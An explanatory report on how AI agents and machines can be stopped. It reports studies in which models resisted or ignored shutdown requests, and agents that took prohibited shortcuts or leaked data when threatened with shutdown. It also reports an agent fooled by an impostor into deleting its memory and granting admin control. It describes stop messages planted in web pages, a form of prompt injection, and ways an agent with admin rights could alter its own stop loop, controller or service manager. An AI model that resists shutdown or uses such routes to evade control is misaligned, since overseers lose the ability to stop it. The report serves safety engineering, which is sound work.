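Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests with no signature and no named operator, so the stop request arrived as ordinary text. They report that non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. These increases are somewhat exaggerated because the smaller set counts every reply without a decision as non-compliant, while the main set does not. A fairer comparison is the share of replies that stopped, which on Terminal-Bench fell from 74% to 53% for Qwen, from 94% to 71% for Kimi and from 94% to 77% for Fable 5. For DeepSeek it rose from 72% to 93%, perhaps because the model had fewer reply rules to get wrong.

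Another test gave 19 models a plain order to stop, again without a signature, once in each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen failed to comply in at most 10% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, failed in 78%, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 44%, although Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 never failed. An operator who replaces one model with another from the same developer therefore can't assume that the new one will obey a stop order as reliably.

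### Whether the tests look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues did not measure whether the agents recognised that they were being tested, but they asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. When the transcripts included the shutdown exchange, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat.

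The SWE-chat figure is encouraging, since the same judges gave transcripts of real use from another collection an average of 0.81. But the shutdown request still stands out, as the SWE-chat recordings scored 0.43 without it.

The method also cannot detect an agent that acts earlier to prevent anyone from sending the request. The theorems of Elliott Thornley, a member of the team, predict this behaviour. The method tests only agents pursuing their assigned task, so it gives no information about an agent that acquired a harmful goal in training.

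### The high rates of 2025

An earlier experiment produced much higher figures. Thorstad recounts that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

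Instructions about shutdown changed these rates greatly, but not equally for every model. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

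Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that much of the resistance to shutdown came from ambiguous instructions. A user had told the models to finish the problems, and nothing in the original set-up established that shutting down mattered more. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when the DeepMind team told three leading models that shutting down took priority and explained how to do it. It did not return when the team also told the models that a more capable system would replace them. If the models believed this, a strong drive for survival should have made them resist.

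Thorstad gives this as one of four reasons not to infer from the experiment that future AI will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The others are that the experiment used only one task, that the task involved no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The later results support some of this caution. Most resistance rates are far lower across a wider range of tasks, and Grok 4.6 is among the most compliant models tested. These results don't prove that the models have improved, because the two experiments differ in almost everything, including what counts as resistance.

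The ambiguity explanation is convincing but limited, and the original prediction still mostly holds because it never depended on a survival instinct. The experiments suggest that some models put finishing a task ahead of shutting down when the instructions don't say which takes priority, and that stating the priority clearly usually prevents this.

Before an emergency, the operator needs to have a rule in the model's context that gives shutdown priority. That rule could disappear when software condenses a long conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait did.

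### Bad behaviour in ordinary work

Two other studies looked for misbehaviour in realistic settings without trying to provoke it. Both report lower rates than the maths experiment, but neither measured refusals to stop.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in thousands of invented workplace scenarios that contained no malicious request. Each scenario gave the agent a possible motive for misbehaving and the tools to do it. When the motive was a threatened shutdown or restriction, agents took the harmful action, such as disclosing private data or deceiving someone, in 15.8% of cases. The average across all motives was 20.9%, and the highest rate was 26%, when a shortcut would save effort. The 15.8% figure does not measure shutdown resistance, because an agent could leak a file without trying to stay on.

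*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and engineering tasks, some of which involved an approaching shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these runs.

The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not succeed, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. If the same holds for stop commands, agents will be least reliable when obeying means certain failure at the task, as it usually does.

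### Stop messages placed in what an agent reads

So far the stop commands have come from the agent's operator, but a website's owner may also want to stop someone else's agent, for example one that is collecting personal data from the site. The owner cannot access the model or its host but can put a message on the pages the agent reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KillBench to measure how well this works.

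The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests on seven test websites. The requests fell into eight categories, including harassment, misinformation and scanning websites for weaknesses. The stop message was always on the second page that the agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused the task read it. A run counted as halted only if the agent stopped as soon as it reached the message. On a real site, an agent might miss the page or drop the message, and fewer would stop.

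Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of message. They also put each one where an agent would encounter it while doing 250 legitimate tasks. With no message, the agent completed the tasks 78.7% of the time.

| Kind of message | Harmful runs halted, average over models | Legitimate tasks still completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| Text selected by an automated search for what persuades models that their task is illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
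| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised against one small model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Averaged over the four messages, GPT-5.2 halted in 46% of harmful runs and Gemma 4 in 9%. The highest single result was 98%, when a version of Grok 4.3 that could see images received the automatically selected text. An agent's owner can weaken the effect by telling the agent to disregard such messages. With that instruction, the two strongest kinds of message halted 16% and 8% of runs. These are averages of single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

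The last column shows the more serious problem with deploying such a message. The handwritten command stopped malicious and legitimate agents alike, so it is closer to a blockade of the website than a kill switch. The automatically selected text let more legitimate work continue, but still stopped about three quarters of it. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads, so that fewer legitimate agents encounter them.

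A site owner's stop message also conflicts with ordinary security, because it reaches an agent the same way as prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a web page or file redirects the agent. Developers are trying to make models ignore instructions that arrive this way, and if they succeed, the stop message will no longer work either.

### Stop commands from the wrong person

An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. In the tests without signatures, Biyani and colleagues also hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the agents read during their work. The agents should have ignored these planted requests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. The samples are small, but the pattern is roughly the reverse of the one for genuine requests. The three models that stopped most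 often for planted requests had each complied with more than 90% of the genuine ones, while Qwen had ignored nearly half.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. One agent, Ash, took orders from its owner, Chris, over the chat service Discord. A researcher with no authority over Ash changed their display name to "Chris" and began giving it orders.

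Ash refused in the channel where it and the researcher had already been talking, because Discord gives each account a permanent number and the researcher's had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative control. Shapira and colleagues also list a system shutdown among the orders it complied with, but in their caption to that exchange they describe the agent only as beginning to prepare one.

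False commands can also come from other agents. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared set of rules and later edited them. Ash then emailed a second agent and tried to get it to shut down.

The immediate remedy for the impostor is to check the permanent account number instead of the name. Shapira and colleagues point out that this works only on Discord, and that an agent reachable through several services needs something like a cryptographic signature. But a signature helps only if the agent or other software checks it. In the main tests by Biyani and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol almost always stopped, yet it had confirmed the signature in only 7% to 23% of tests, depending on the collection. This did no harm because all the requests were genuine, but a model that stops without checking would be easy to fool with a forged request. It is safer for conventional code to verify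 the sender before the message reaches the model.

Strict checks can also lock out someone with a good reason to intervene. Perez uses the example of an escalator, whose stop button anyone may press because stopping is generally safe, although a needless stop can injure riders. Even when anyone may press the button, it's possible that nobody will. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died.

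The amount of proof an agent demands should therefore depend on what the command does. A pause that people can easily reverse needs less proof than an order to delete files. Ash applied the same weak test to both, and the deletion and the loss of administrative control caused most of the damage.

### The model writes and another program acts

In a different test, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then answered the next person who addressed it. Ash could not halt its own processing. Its announcements were only text, and OpenClaw kept passing new messages to the model.

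The figures for compliance are also figures about text. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model wrote the name of a tool, and a conventional program ran the matching function and added the result to the conversation. This continued until the model announced that it had finished or the program had counted ten calls. With one line added, the loop looks like this:

```
calls = 0
while calls < 10:
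    reply = model(conversation)
    if reply announces the end of the task: break
    if stop_requested: break        # the added line
    result = run_tool(reply)
    add result to conversation
    calls = calls + 1
```

The loop can end in three ways. One is the model's announcement, which depends on the model's cooperation. The other two, the limit of ten calls and the added line, work whatever the model writes, because the program does not run the next tool. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the controlling program blocked every task command that a model proposed after the shutdown request, so even the most defiant reply had no effect. An obedient reply, such as "stop", also has no effect until a program acts on it.

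If the surrounding program works and the person can reach it, a model that complies 50% of the time is therefore as easy to stop as one that complies 99% of the time. The added line does not interrupt a tool that is already running, and the faults Khan found in agent frameworks can prevent a stop even when the model complies.

It also fails if the model can use its tools to change the program. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could run any command on their machines, some of them with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. With that much access, a model can output a command that alters the loop, removes the added line or starts a second copy of the program without that line.

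## Stopping a program from the operating system, hypervisor or watchdog

An operator who can't rely on any code inside the application can have the operating system end it, as Summer Yue did on the Mac mini. This is an enforced stop, but the operating system can't carry it out while the program is using the only processor core. A core runs one stream of instructions at a time, so the operating system isn't running while the program is.

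### How the operating system takes back the processor

*Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), a textbook chapter, describes two ways for an operating system to regain control of the processor from a running program. The first, used in early versions of the Macintosh operating system, is to wait for the program to hand control back. A program does this whenever it requests a service, such as opening a file, or makes an error, such as dividing by zero. A program stuck in an infinite loop might do neither, in which case the user had to reboot the machine.

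Modern systems use a timer interrupt, a signal from a clock device that makes the processor break off and run part of the kernel. It works like this:

1. As the machine starts, the kernel tells the processor which code to run when the timer fires, and starts the timer.
2. The kernel switches the processor to user mode, in which some instructions are unavailable, and lets the program run.
3. Some milliseconds later the timer fires. The processor saves the program's place, switches to kernel mode, where every instruction is available, and jumps to the kernel's code.
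4. The kernel resumes the program, runs another one or ends it.

The program cannot prevent the third step, because the processor lets only code in kernel mode change the timer or choose what runs when it fires. Without that restriction, a program could set the timer to go off once a year, as the course notes for Harvard CS 61 point out. The program also cannot overwrite the kernel's code, because the processor checks each memory access against limits that the kernel has set. If the program oversteps those limits, the processor passes control to the kernel, which usually ends the program.

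The timer, the two modes and the memory checks are all built into the hardware, so a "software" stop already depends on hardware. A kernel without these features could do little more than the early Macintosh did. The argument that only hardware can guarantee a stop therefore draws too sharp a contrast, because hardware takes the processor away from the program in either case. The remaining dispute is whether people can trust the kernel to use the processor properly afterwards.

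### Requests and forced kills

On Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems, people stop a process (a running program) by sending it a signal. SIGTERM is a cooperative stop because the kernel delivers only a request to terminate. According to Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, a process can respond to SIGTERM with its own code, ignore it, or block it so that it stays pending. Sending SIGTERM again while it is blocked doesn't help, because the kernel keeps only one pending copy. If a process ignores SIGTERM, the programs it starts inherit that setting.

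No process can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The kernel acts on it without running any more of the program's code, so the program gets no chance to clean up. If the program is in an infinite loop, the next timer interrupt brings the processor into the kernel, which finds the signal and ends the process instead of returning to it.

Most Linux systems combine the two signals through systemd, which starts and supervises background programs. According to its manual, systemd by default sends SIGTERM, waits for a set time and then sends SIGKILL to any processes still running. The wait gives programs time to clean up, but a stuck program can't delay SIGKILL beyond the time limit.

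Services that report their status to systemd can request an extension of that deadline. Systemd allows the extension for as long as the requests keep arriving, so a faulty or uncooperative service could postpone its own forced kill indefinitely. An administrator who notices can send SIGKILL directly.

An operator who wants to examine a misbehaving program can suspend it with SIGSTOP, which a process cannot catch, block or ignore. Linux can also freeze a whole group of processes at once. Their memory stays intact, and the operator can kill them later without letting them run again.

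### When a forced kill is late or incomplete

Even SIGKILL sometimes has no visible effect, as the Linux engineer Chris Down explains in *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (2024). When a program reads from a disk, the disk hardware often writes directly into the computer's memory. The kernel has to keep that memory reserved until the transfer ends, so it may put the process into uninterruptible sleep, during which SIGKILL cannot end it. If the transfer never finishes, the process never exits. The service manager then records "Processes still around after final SIGKILL" and marks the service as failed. A person, or software written for the purpose, must decide whether to reboot the machine.

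Linux developers have made this rarer by adding a kind of wait that a fatal signal can end, and Down notes that the kernel now uses it widely. A process stuck in the older kind of wait executes none of its own instructions while it waits, and the pending SIGKILL ends it before it can execute any more. But the device may still complete the transfer, and the leftover process may hold memory or locks that make it unsafe to start a replacement.

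A more serious gap is that a SIGKILL sent only to the parent process doesn't stop the child processes it has started. By default, systemd kills all the processes that belong to a service. An administrator can restrict this to the main process, but the manual recommends against it because the others may "remain running even while their service is considered stopped".

Killing a family of processes one by one can also fail. If an operator lists five processes and kills them in order, the fifth may start a sixth before it is killed. The sixth isn't on the list, so it survives and can start more. *Control Group v2*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a single command that kills every process in a group and its subgroups, even if they are starting new processes or moving between groups at the time. The command doesn't affect anything outside the group, so if an AI agent has scheduled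 a script to run at midnight through a separate service, the script will still run.

A killed program may also be restarted. The manual for the service manager systemd recommends automatic restart after a failure for long-running services. If an operator sends SIGKILL to the main process of such a service, systemd treats this as a failure and starts the program again, by default after 100 milliseconds. The operator has to give the stop command to systemd, which then kills the program without restarting it.

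In 2015 David Strauss reported, in *Auto-restart gets in the way of explicit stop requests*, that systemd sometimes restarted a service after an explicit stop command. If the program ignored SIGTERM for too long and systemd had to use SIGKILL, systemd counted the result as a failure, which could trigger an automatic restart. According to the current manual, an explicit stop no longer leads to a restart.

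### Virtual machines and management controllers

SIGKILL is unreliable if the kernel that should carry it out has hung or is under an intruder's control. Many servers also have a hypervisor below the kernel, which runs each operating system in a virtual machine and can stop that whole virtual machine without help from the kernel inside.

Processors with virtualisation support add a separate privilege level for the hypervisor. On Intel's chips, the hypervisor can take control back from a virtual machine when a hardware interrupt arrives, even if the kernel inside has switched off its own interrupts.

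Hypervisors also offer both a requested and a forced stop. In libvirt, a common toolkit for managing virtual machines on Linux, the `shutdown` command asks the operating system inside the virtual machine to shut down in an orderly way. The `destroy` command ends the virtual machine whether or not it responds, like cutting its power. With KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, each virtual machine is an ordinary process on the host, so a forced stop ultimately relies on a SIGKILL from the host's kernel and has the same weaknesses. An uninterruptible wait can delay it, and cloud software that keeps a fixed number of machines running may start a replacement.

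If the hypervisor fails as well, an administrator can often use the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard with its own processor, memory and network connection. It runs on standby power, so it works even when the server is off. It cuts the main power on command, whatever state the server's software is in. This also stops every other program on the server.

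The controller runs its own software, which can also have flaws. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them bypass the login in MegaRAC, controller software found in servers from several manufacturers.

On many servers, programs with administrator rights can also send commands to the controller through an internal connection, without a password. An AI agent with such rights could change the controller's settings or add accounts to it. An owner who wants an independent stop has to restrict that connection and not give the agent administrator rights.

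### A key that applications cannot intercept

All these stops work only if the operator's command reaches the host. A program that controls the screen could interfere by showing a false message that it has closed, or a fake login window that records the user's password.

Windows NT, released in 1993, guards against this with a secure attention key, Ctrl-Alt-Delete, which gives the user a reliable way to reach software that can stop a program. When Windows starts, its login software reserves this key combination, and no application can take it over or block it. Pressing it brings up a screen that applications cannot draw on. From there the user can sign out, or open Task Manager and end a program.

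The idea behind it comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks a program's every attempt to use a resource such as a file or a device. Like the monitors Schneider later described, it must resist tampering and provide complete mediation. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely.

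Windows uses Ctrl-Alt-Delete to mediate access to the keyboard in this way. Windows and Linux are designed to meet Anderson's first two requirements but fall far short of the third, because each contains tens of millions of lines of code. Malicious code that gets into the Windows kernel can intercept even Ctrl-Alt-Delete.

The key also helps only a person at the keyboard, and Yue was holding a phone. For an agent on a remote server, the nearest equivalent is an administrator's connection that the agent's account cannot read, block or close.

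### How a watchdog works

A signal or a key press needs someone to notice the trouble. A watchdog does not, because it resets a system whenever a regular sign of health fails to arrive. Suppose a machine's software signals a hardware watchdog every 200 milliseconds:

1. The watchdog counts down from 500 milliseconds.
2. Each signal sets the count back to 500.
3. The software hangs, and the signals cease.
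4. The count reaches zero, and the watchdog resets the processor, which starts its software again from the beginning.

The delay depends on when the software hangs. If it hangs immediately after a signal, the full 500 milliseconds have to pass. If it hangs just before the next signal is due, only 300 remain. Suppose the reset and restart take another 150 milliseconds:

```
shortest delay: 500 − 200 + 150 = 450 ms
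longest delay:  500 + 150       = 650 ms
```

A guarantee has to be based on the longest delay, which is the timeout plus the reset time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 18 metres in 650 milliseconds. A shorter timeout would reduce the distance, but it would also make the watchdog more likely to reset healthy software that was briefly busy.

The service manager systemd provides a software watchdog. If a service fails to check in by its deadline, systemd sends it SIGABRT, a signal the program can catch, and then SIGKILL if the program is still running after a further delay. With 30 seconds allowed between check-ins and 90 seconds for the abort, a stuck program could last two minutes. Depending on the settings, systemd then restarts the program, so a watchdog of either kind is usually used to recover a service, not to keep it off.

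### When a stuck program goes on signalling

The calculation assumes that a faulty program falls silent. Many do not. A machine's software often consists of several tasks that take turns on the processor, and a programmer may put the watchdog signal in the code that runs on each timer interrupt:

```
every 1 ms, on the timer interrupt:
    signal the watchdog
```

This code runs even if every task has died, so the watchdog detects almost nothing except a failure of the interrupt itself. A better design makes the signal depend on the tasks:

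```
every 200 ms:
    if every task has checked in since last time:
        clear the check-ins
        signal the watchdog
```

Engineers have also made watchdogs harder to satisfy by accident. A windowed watchdog accepts a signal only during part of its countdown, for example between 150 and 250 milliseconds after the last one, and treats an early signal as a fault. This catches a program stuck in a loop that signals constantly. A question-and-answer watchdog sends the software a changing number, and the software has to return the correct result of a calculation in time. If each task supplies part of the calculation, the answer will be wrong when any task has stopped running.

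| Fault | Simple watchdog | Windowed watchdog | Question-and-answer watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole processor hangs | Resets | Resets | Resets |
| A loop signals constantly | Misses it | Resets | Resets |
| A task dies, but an interrupt goes on signalling at the normal rate | Misses it | Misses it | Resets only if the answer needs that task |
| An intruder's code, or a program with a goal of staying on, signals correctly | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

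The limit in the last row applies to the whole method. A program can still do the calculation after an intruder has changed the rest of its code. A watchdog is good at catching hangs, but it can't detect whether a program that responds correctly is doing what people intended.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

How much a watchdog can miss became an issue in court after drivers reported that Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves. Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for accelerator pedals that stuck or got trapped by floor mats. Congress asked whether electronics could also be to blame, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA brought in NASA engineers.

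In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation released the results of the ten-month study. NASA's engineers had analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation. They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration, and the two pedal defects remained the only known causes. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Michael Kirsch of NASA made the narrower claim that NASA had "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Toyota welcomed the study and called its throttle system "well-designed and well-tested" in a statement that WardsAuto reported.

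The software came under scrutiny again in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry when it crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists Bookout and the representatives of Schwarz's estate as plaintiffs. One of their experts was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines. Barr (2013) acknowledges in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that lawyers for people suing Toyota had hired him.

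According to Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr and three colleagues had access to the source code for about 18 months. The engine computer ran 24 tasks, and a single corrupted bit in the operating system's records could kill one of them without stopping the rest. Barr concentrated on one task, called Task X in court because its real name was confidential. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of the official findings, reports that Barr called it the "kitchen-sink" task because it did so much, including throttle control and cruise control.

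Barr argued that Toyota's Task X also contained all five fail-safe modes meant to limit or cut the engine's power. If Task X stopped running, the driver would lose control of the throttle and the car would lose those protections at the same time. The separate task that drove the throttle motor could keep following the last command it had received.

The watchdog should have caught this, but Toyota's software signalled the watchdog from a timer interrupt, the weak design described above. Barr concluded that the watchdog could never detect the death of most tasks, and that it allowed processor overloads of up to 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres. Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died, based on vehicle tests and analysis of the code. The watchdog reset the computer in one case. Other mechanisms intervened in eight cases, but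 in four of those only if the driver changed the pressure on a pedal. In the remaining 15, the death went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

In one test the engineers killed a task while a car's cruise control was returning it to 68 miles an hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. In another, the driver's foot was resting on the brake when they killed the task, and a fail-safe intervened only after the driver lifted that foot completely, which few drivers would do in a car that was speeding up.

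Barr testified that the undetected death of Task X more likely than not caused Bookout's crash, but he could not identify the particular defect with certainty. Restarting the car removed the evidence. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before the jury decided on any punitive damages.

The two findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. NASA looked for a fault that could cause these accelerations and found none. Barr's tests began by deliberately killing a task, so they show what the car did after such a fault, not how often one occurred on the road. Barr also maintained that NASA had worked from wrong information. For example, NASA believed that the main processor's memory had hardware protection against flipped bits, but Barr said it had none. NASA's result is therefore weaker than LaHood made it sound, but nobody has proved that software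 caused this crash or any other.

The National Research Council had reviewed the work of the regulator, NHTSA, before the trial. According to Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe*, the council concluded in 2012 that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, but found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer public concerns about automotive electronics. NASA's researchers also noted that a car's brakes are much more powerful than its engine, even at full throttle.

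The criticism of the watchdog concerns how the code was arranged, so it does not depend on what caused the crash. Barr, who made the criticism, was a paid expert but had read the code. He pointed out that a second chip already monitored the main processor and received the necessary inputs. Toyota could simply have programmed that chip to reset the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle failed to close, at no extra cost per car. Such a check tests whether the machine responds to the person, which no signal that the software is running properly can establish.

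### What the operator has to trust

Once the kernel has acted on a SIGKILL, the process is guaranteed to execute no more of its own instructions, provided that the processor, the firmware that starts it and the kernel work correctly and the program has only ordinary user rights. This usually takes milliseconds. The guarantee covers hangs, bugs, hostile code and goals that conflict with stopping, as long as they stay within the process. To extend it to child processes and restarts, the operator must also trust the service manager and its settings.

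The operator partly controls whether the assumption about user rights holds. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues sometimes had administrator rights, which usually let a program change the service manager's settings or load its own code into the kernel. Running an agent as an ordinary user inside a virtual machine removes those options, unless the kernel or hypervisor has a flaw.

Operating systems and hypervisors have both had such flaws. Dirty Pipe, made public in 2022, let an ordinary program on many Linux machines overwrite files it was only allowed to read, and so gain administrator rights. VENOM, found in 2015, was a bug in the simulated floppy-disk drive that several hypervisors used. It could let an intruder with administrator rights in a virtual machine run code on the host, and it had been there since 2004.

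Developers fixed both, but nobody can rule out similar flaws in systems of this size. Formally verified kernels such as seL4 are the exception, and some researchers are designing hypervisors to contain AI models. On ordinary systems, the guarantee holds only if no such flaw remains, and it is most likely to fail against an intruder or a capable agent that is trying to escape.

The operator may also not notice a failure of this kind. Intruders who control a kernel commonly use it to hide their programs from the list of running processes. An operator on such a machine could send SIGKILL and see the process disappear from the list while it kept running.

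## Emergency stops that do not pass through software

On a typical factory machine, pressing the red emergency button breaks an electrical circuit and cuts power to the motor, whatever the machine's computer is doing. People who argue that only hardware can guarantee a stop usually have a circuit like this in mind.

### From the red button to the motor

The circuit runs from the button through a safety relay to two contactors. A contactor is a heavy-duty switch in the motor's power cable. Current through a coil holds it closed, and a spring opens it when that current stops. The safety relay contains two lighter switches of the same kind and controls the current to the contactors' coils.

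While the machine runs, current flows through two separate loops of wire, called channels, each with its own contacts inside the button. Each channel holds one of the safety relay's switches closed. Those switches are in series, so if either opens, both contactors lose their coil current. The contactors are also in series, so either can cut off the motor. Pressing the button has these effects:

1. The plunger pushes the contacts in both channels apart and latches down.
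2. Current ceases in both channels, and the safety relay's switches spring open.
3. The contactors' coils lose their current, and springs open both contactors.
4. The motor loses power, usually within about a tenth of a second.
5. To restart the machine, someone has to release the button and then press a separate reset. The safety relay restores power only if small auxiliary contacts show that both contactors really opened.

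*Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, requires the button's plunger to act directly on the contacts. In an electrical button, this means that rigid parts force the contacts apart without relying on a spring. The standard also requires that the button cannot latch down without giving the stop command.

An engineer can go through the faults one at a time:

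| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| A wire to the button breaks | The machine stops |
| The circuit loses its own power supply | The machine stops |
| A short circuit bypasses the button's contacts in one channel | The other channel still stops the machine, and the safety relay detects the mismatch and blocks a restart |
| One contactor welds shut | The other contactor still cuts the power, and the safety relay blocks a restart |
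| Both contactors weld shut | The motor keeps running |

### The argument for a hardware channel

The circuit has four advantages over a stop that runs as software on the machine's main computer.

The emergency stop circuit shares no memory, locks or processor time with the program, so a program that hangs or uses up all its memory cannot make the circuit hang too.

The emergency stop circuit has few enough states to analyze completely. Its two button contacts, two relay switches and two contactors can each be open or closed, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A person can check them all in an afternoon. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a series of radiotherapy accidents, Leveson (2017) recalls that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before use, so the remaining failures came mainly from random wear.

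The emergency stop circuit fails towards the safe side. The motor runs only while current flows, so a cut wire has the same effect as a pressed button. Railways used this principle long before computers. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, under which a driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track and then saw no signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The loss of a signal also triggers a stop in a watchdog and in a dead-man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of a handle.

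Finally, no instruction that the machine's computer can execute will rewire the button or hold a contactor closed. Even an intruder with full control of that computer would need someone on site to alter the circuit by hand.

A circuit with these properties meets all three of James Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. It resists tampering by the program, it is small enough to analyse completely, and it provides complete mediation because the motor's only supply passes through the contactors. But the circuit can be this simple only because its task is to detect a pressed button and interrupt one cable, not to judge whether the machine is misbehaving.

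### What ISO 13850 requires

The current edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), is usually known by its number, ISO 13850. It covers all machines except hand-held ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Its main requirements are:

- A single human action starts the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function, without impairing protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
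- It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works before then.
- The reset does not itself start the machine.
- Dangerous movement ends without further action by anyone and without creating new hazards.
- A person deciding whether to press the button does not need to consider what will happen next.

The last requirement makes the designer responsible for the consequences of stopping, because a frightened person has no time to work them out. Few AI agents meet this requirement. An operator who kills an agent halfway through a database change may damage the data, and has to weigh that risk before stopping the agent.

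Emergency stops also have stricter rules on restarting than most software does. The 2006 edition of the ISO standard made manual reset and mechanical latching compulsory. OpenClaw, by contrast, instructs interrupted sessions to resume after an orderly restart.

ISO normally requires each emergency stop button to stop the whole machine. It allows an exception if, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create additional hazards. In that case the designer has to make clear which machinery each button stops.

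Under this standard, even an emergency stop that always works is only a complementary measure, and designers may not use it in place of guards or other safety functions. It also does not count as protection against an unexpected start, so a technician who reaches inside a machine to repair it should not rely on the button.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Removing power is simple, but it isn't always the safest way to stop. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's summary, also states which of them are acceptable in an emergency:

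| Category | What happens to the power | Acceptable in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop removes it immediately | Yes |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then goes off | Yes |
| 2 | It stays on during the stop and afterwards | No |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power once it is still. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* warns that an emergency stop cuts power to the tool at the end of the arm, so the tool may drop whatever it is holding. Similarly, if a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place with an electromagnet, loses power while the workpiece is still spinning, the machine can throw the workpiece across the room. ISO therefore notes that such equipment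 may have to keep running during an emergency stop.

Cutting power immediately can also make a machine take longer to stop. A heavy saw blade without a mechanical brake coasts after its motor loses power, whereas a powered motor could have slowed it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while the machine coasts.

Category 1 has its own weakness, because ordinary software may control the braking. Schneider Electric does not treat the controlled braking as safety-relevant. The manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, in *Protective stop and emergency stop*, says that the motors brake the robot for about one second before the controller removes their power. If the braking software is faulty, an arm moving at 2 metres a second could travel another 2 metres before the power goes off. Category 1 therefore guarantees the power cut later than category 0 does, but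 it leaves the machine in a safer state if the software works.

In a chemical plant, a single switch that cuts all the power could be disastrous. Suppose a reactor contains chemicals that give off heat as they react, and electric pumps circulate cooling water around it. The switch would stop the pumps but not the reaction, so the mixture would heat up. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C rise, so the hotter mixture would produce heat even faster, until the vessel burst or vented its contents. A safe shutdown stops the supply of fresh chemicals and keeps the cooling on.

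Perez describes the equipment that does this, a safety instrumented system made up of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves. It brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers commonly choose how each part moves when power or signal is lost, so that the loss drives the plant towards that state. For the reactor, springs might close the valve that admits chemicals and open the one that admits cooling water. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if the system fails.

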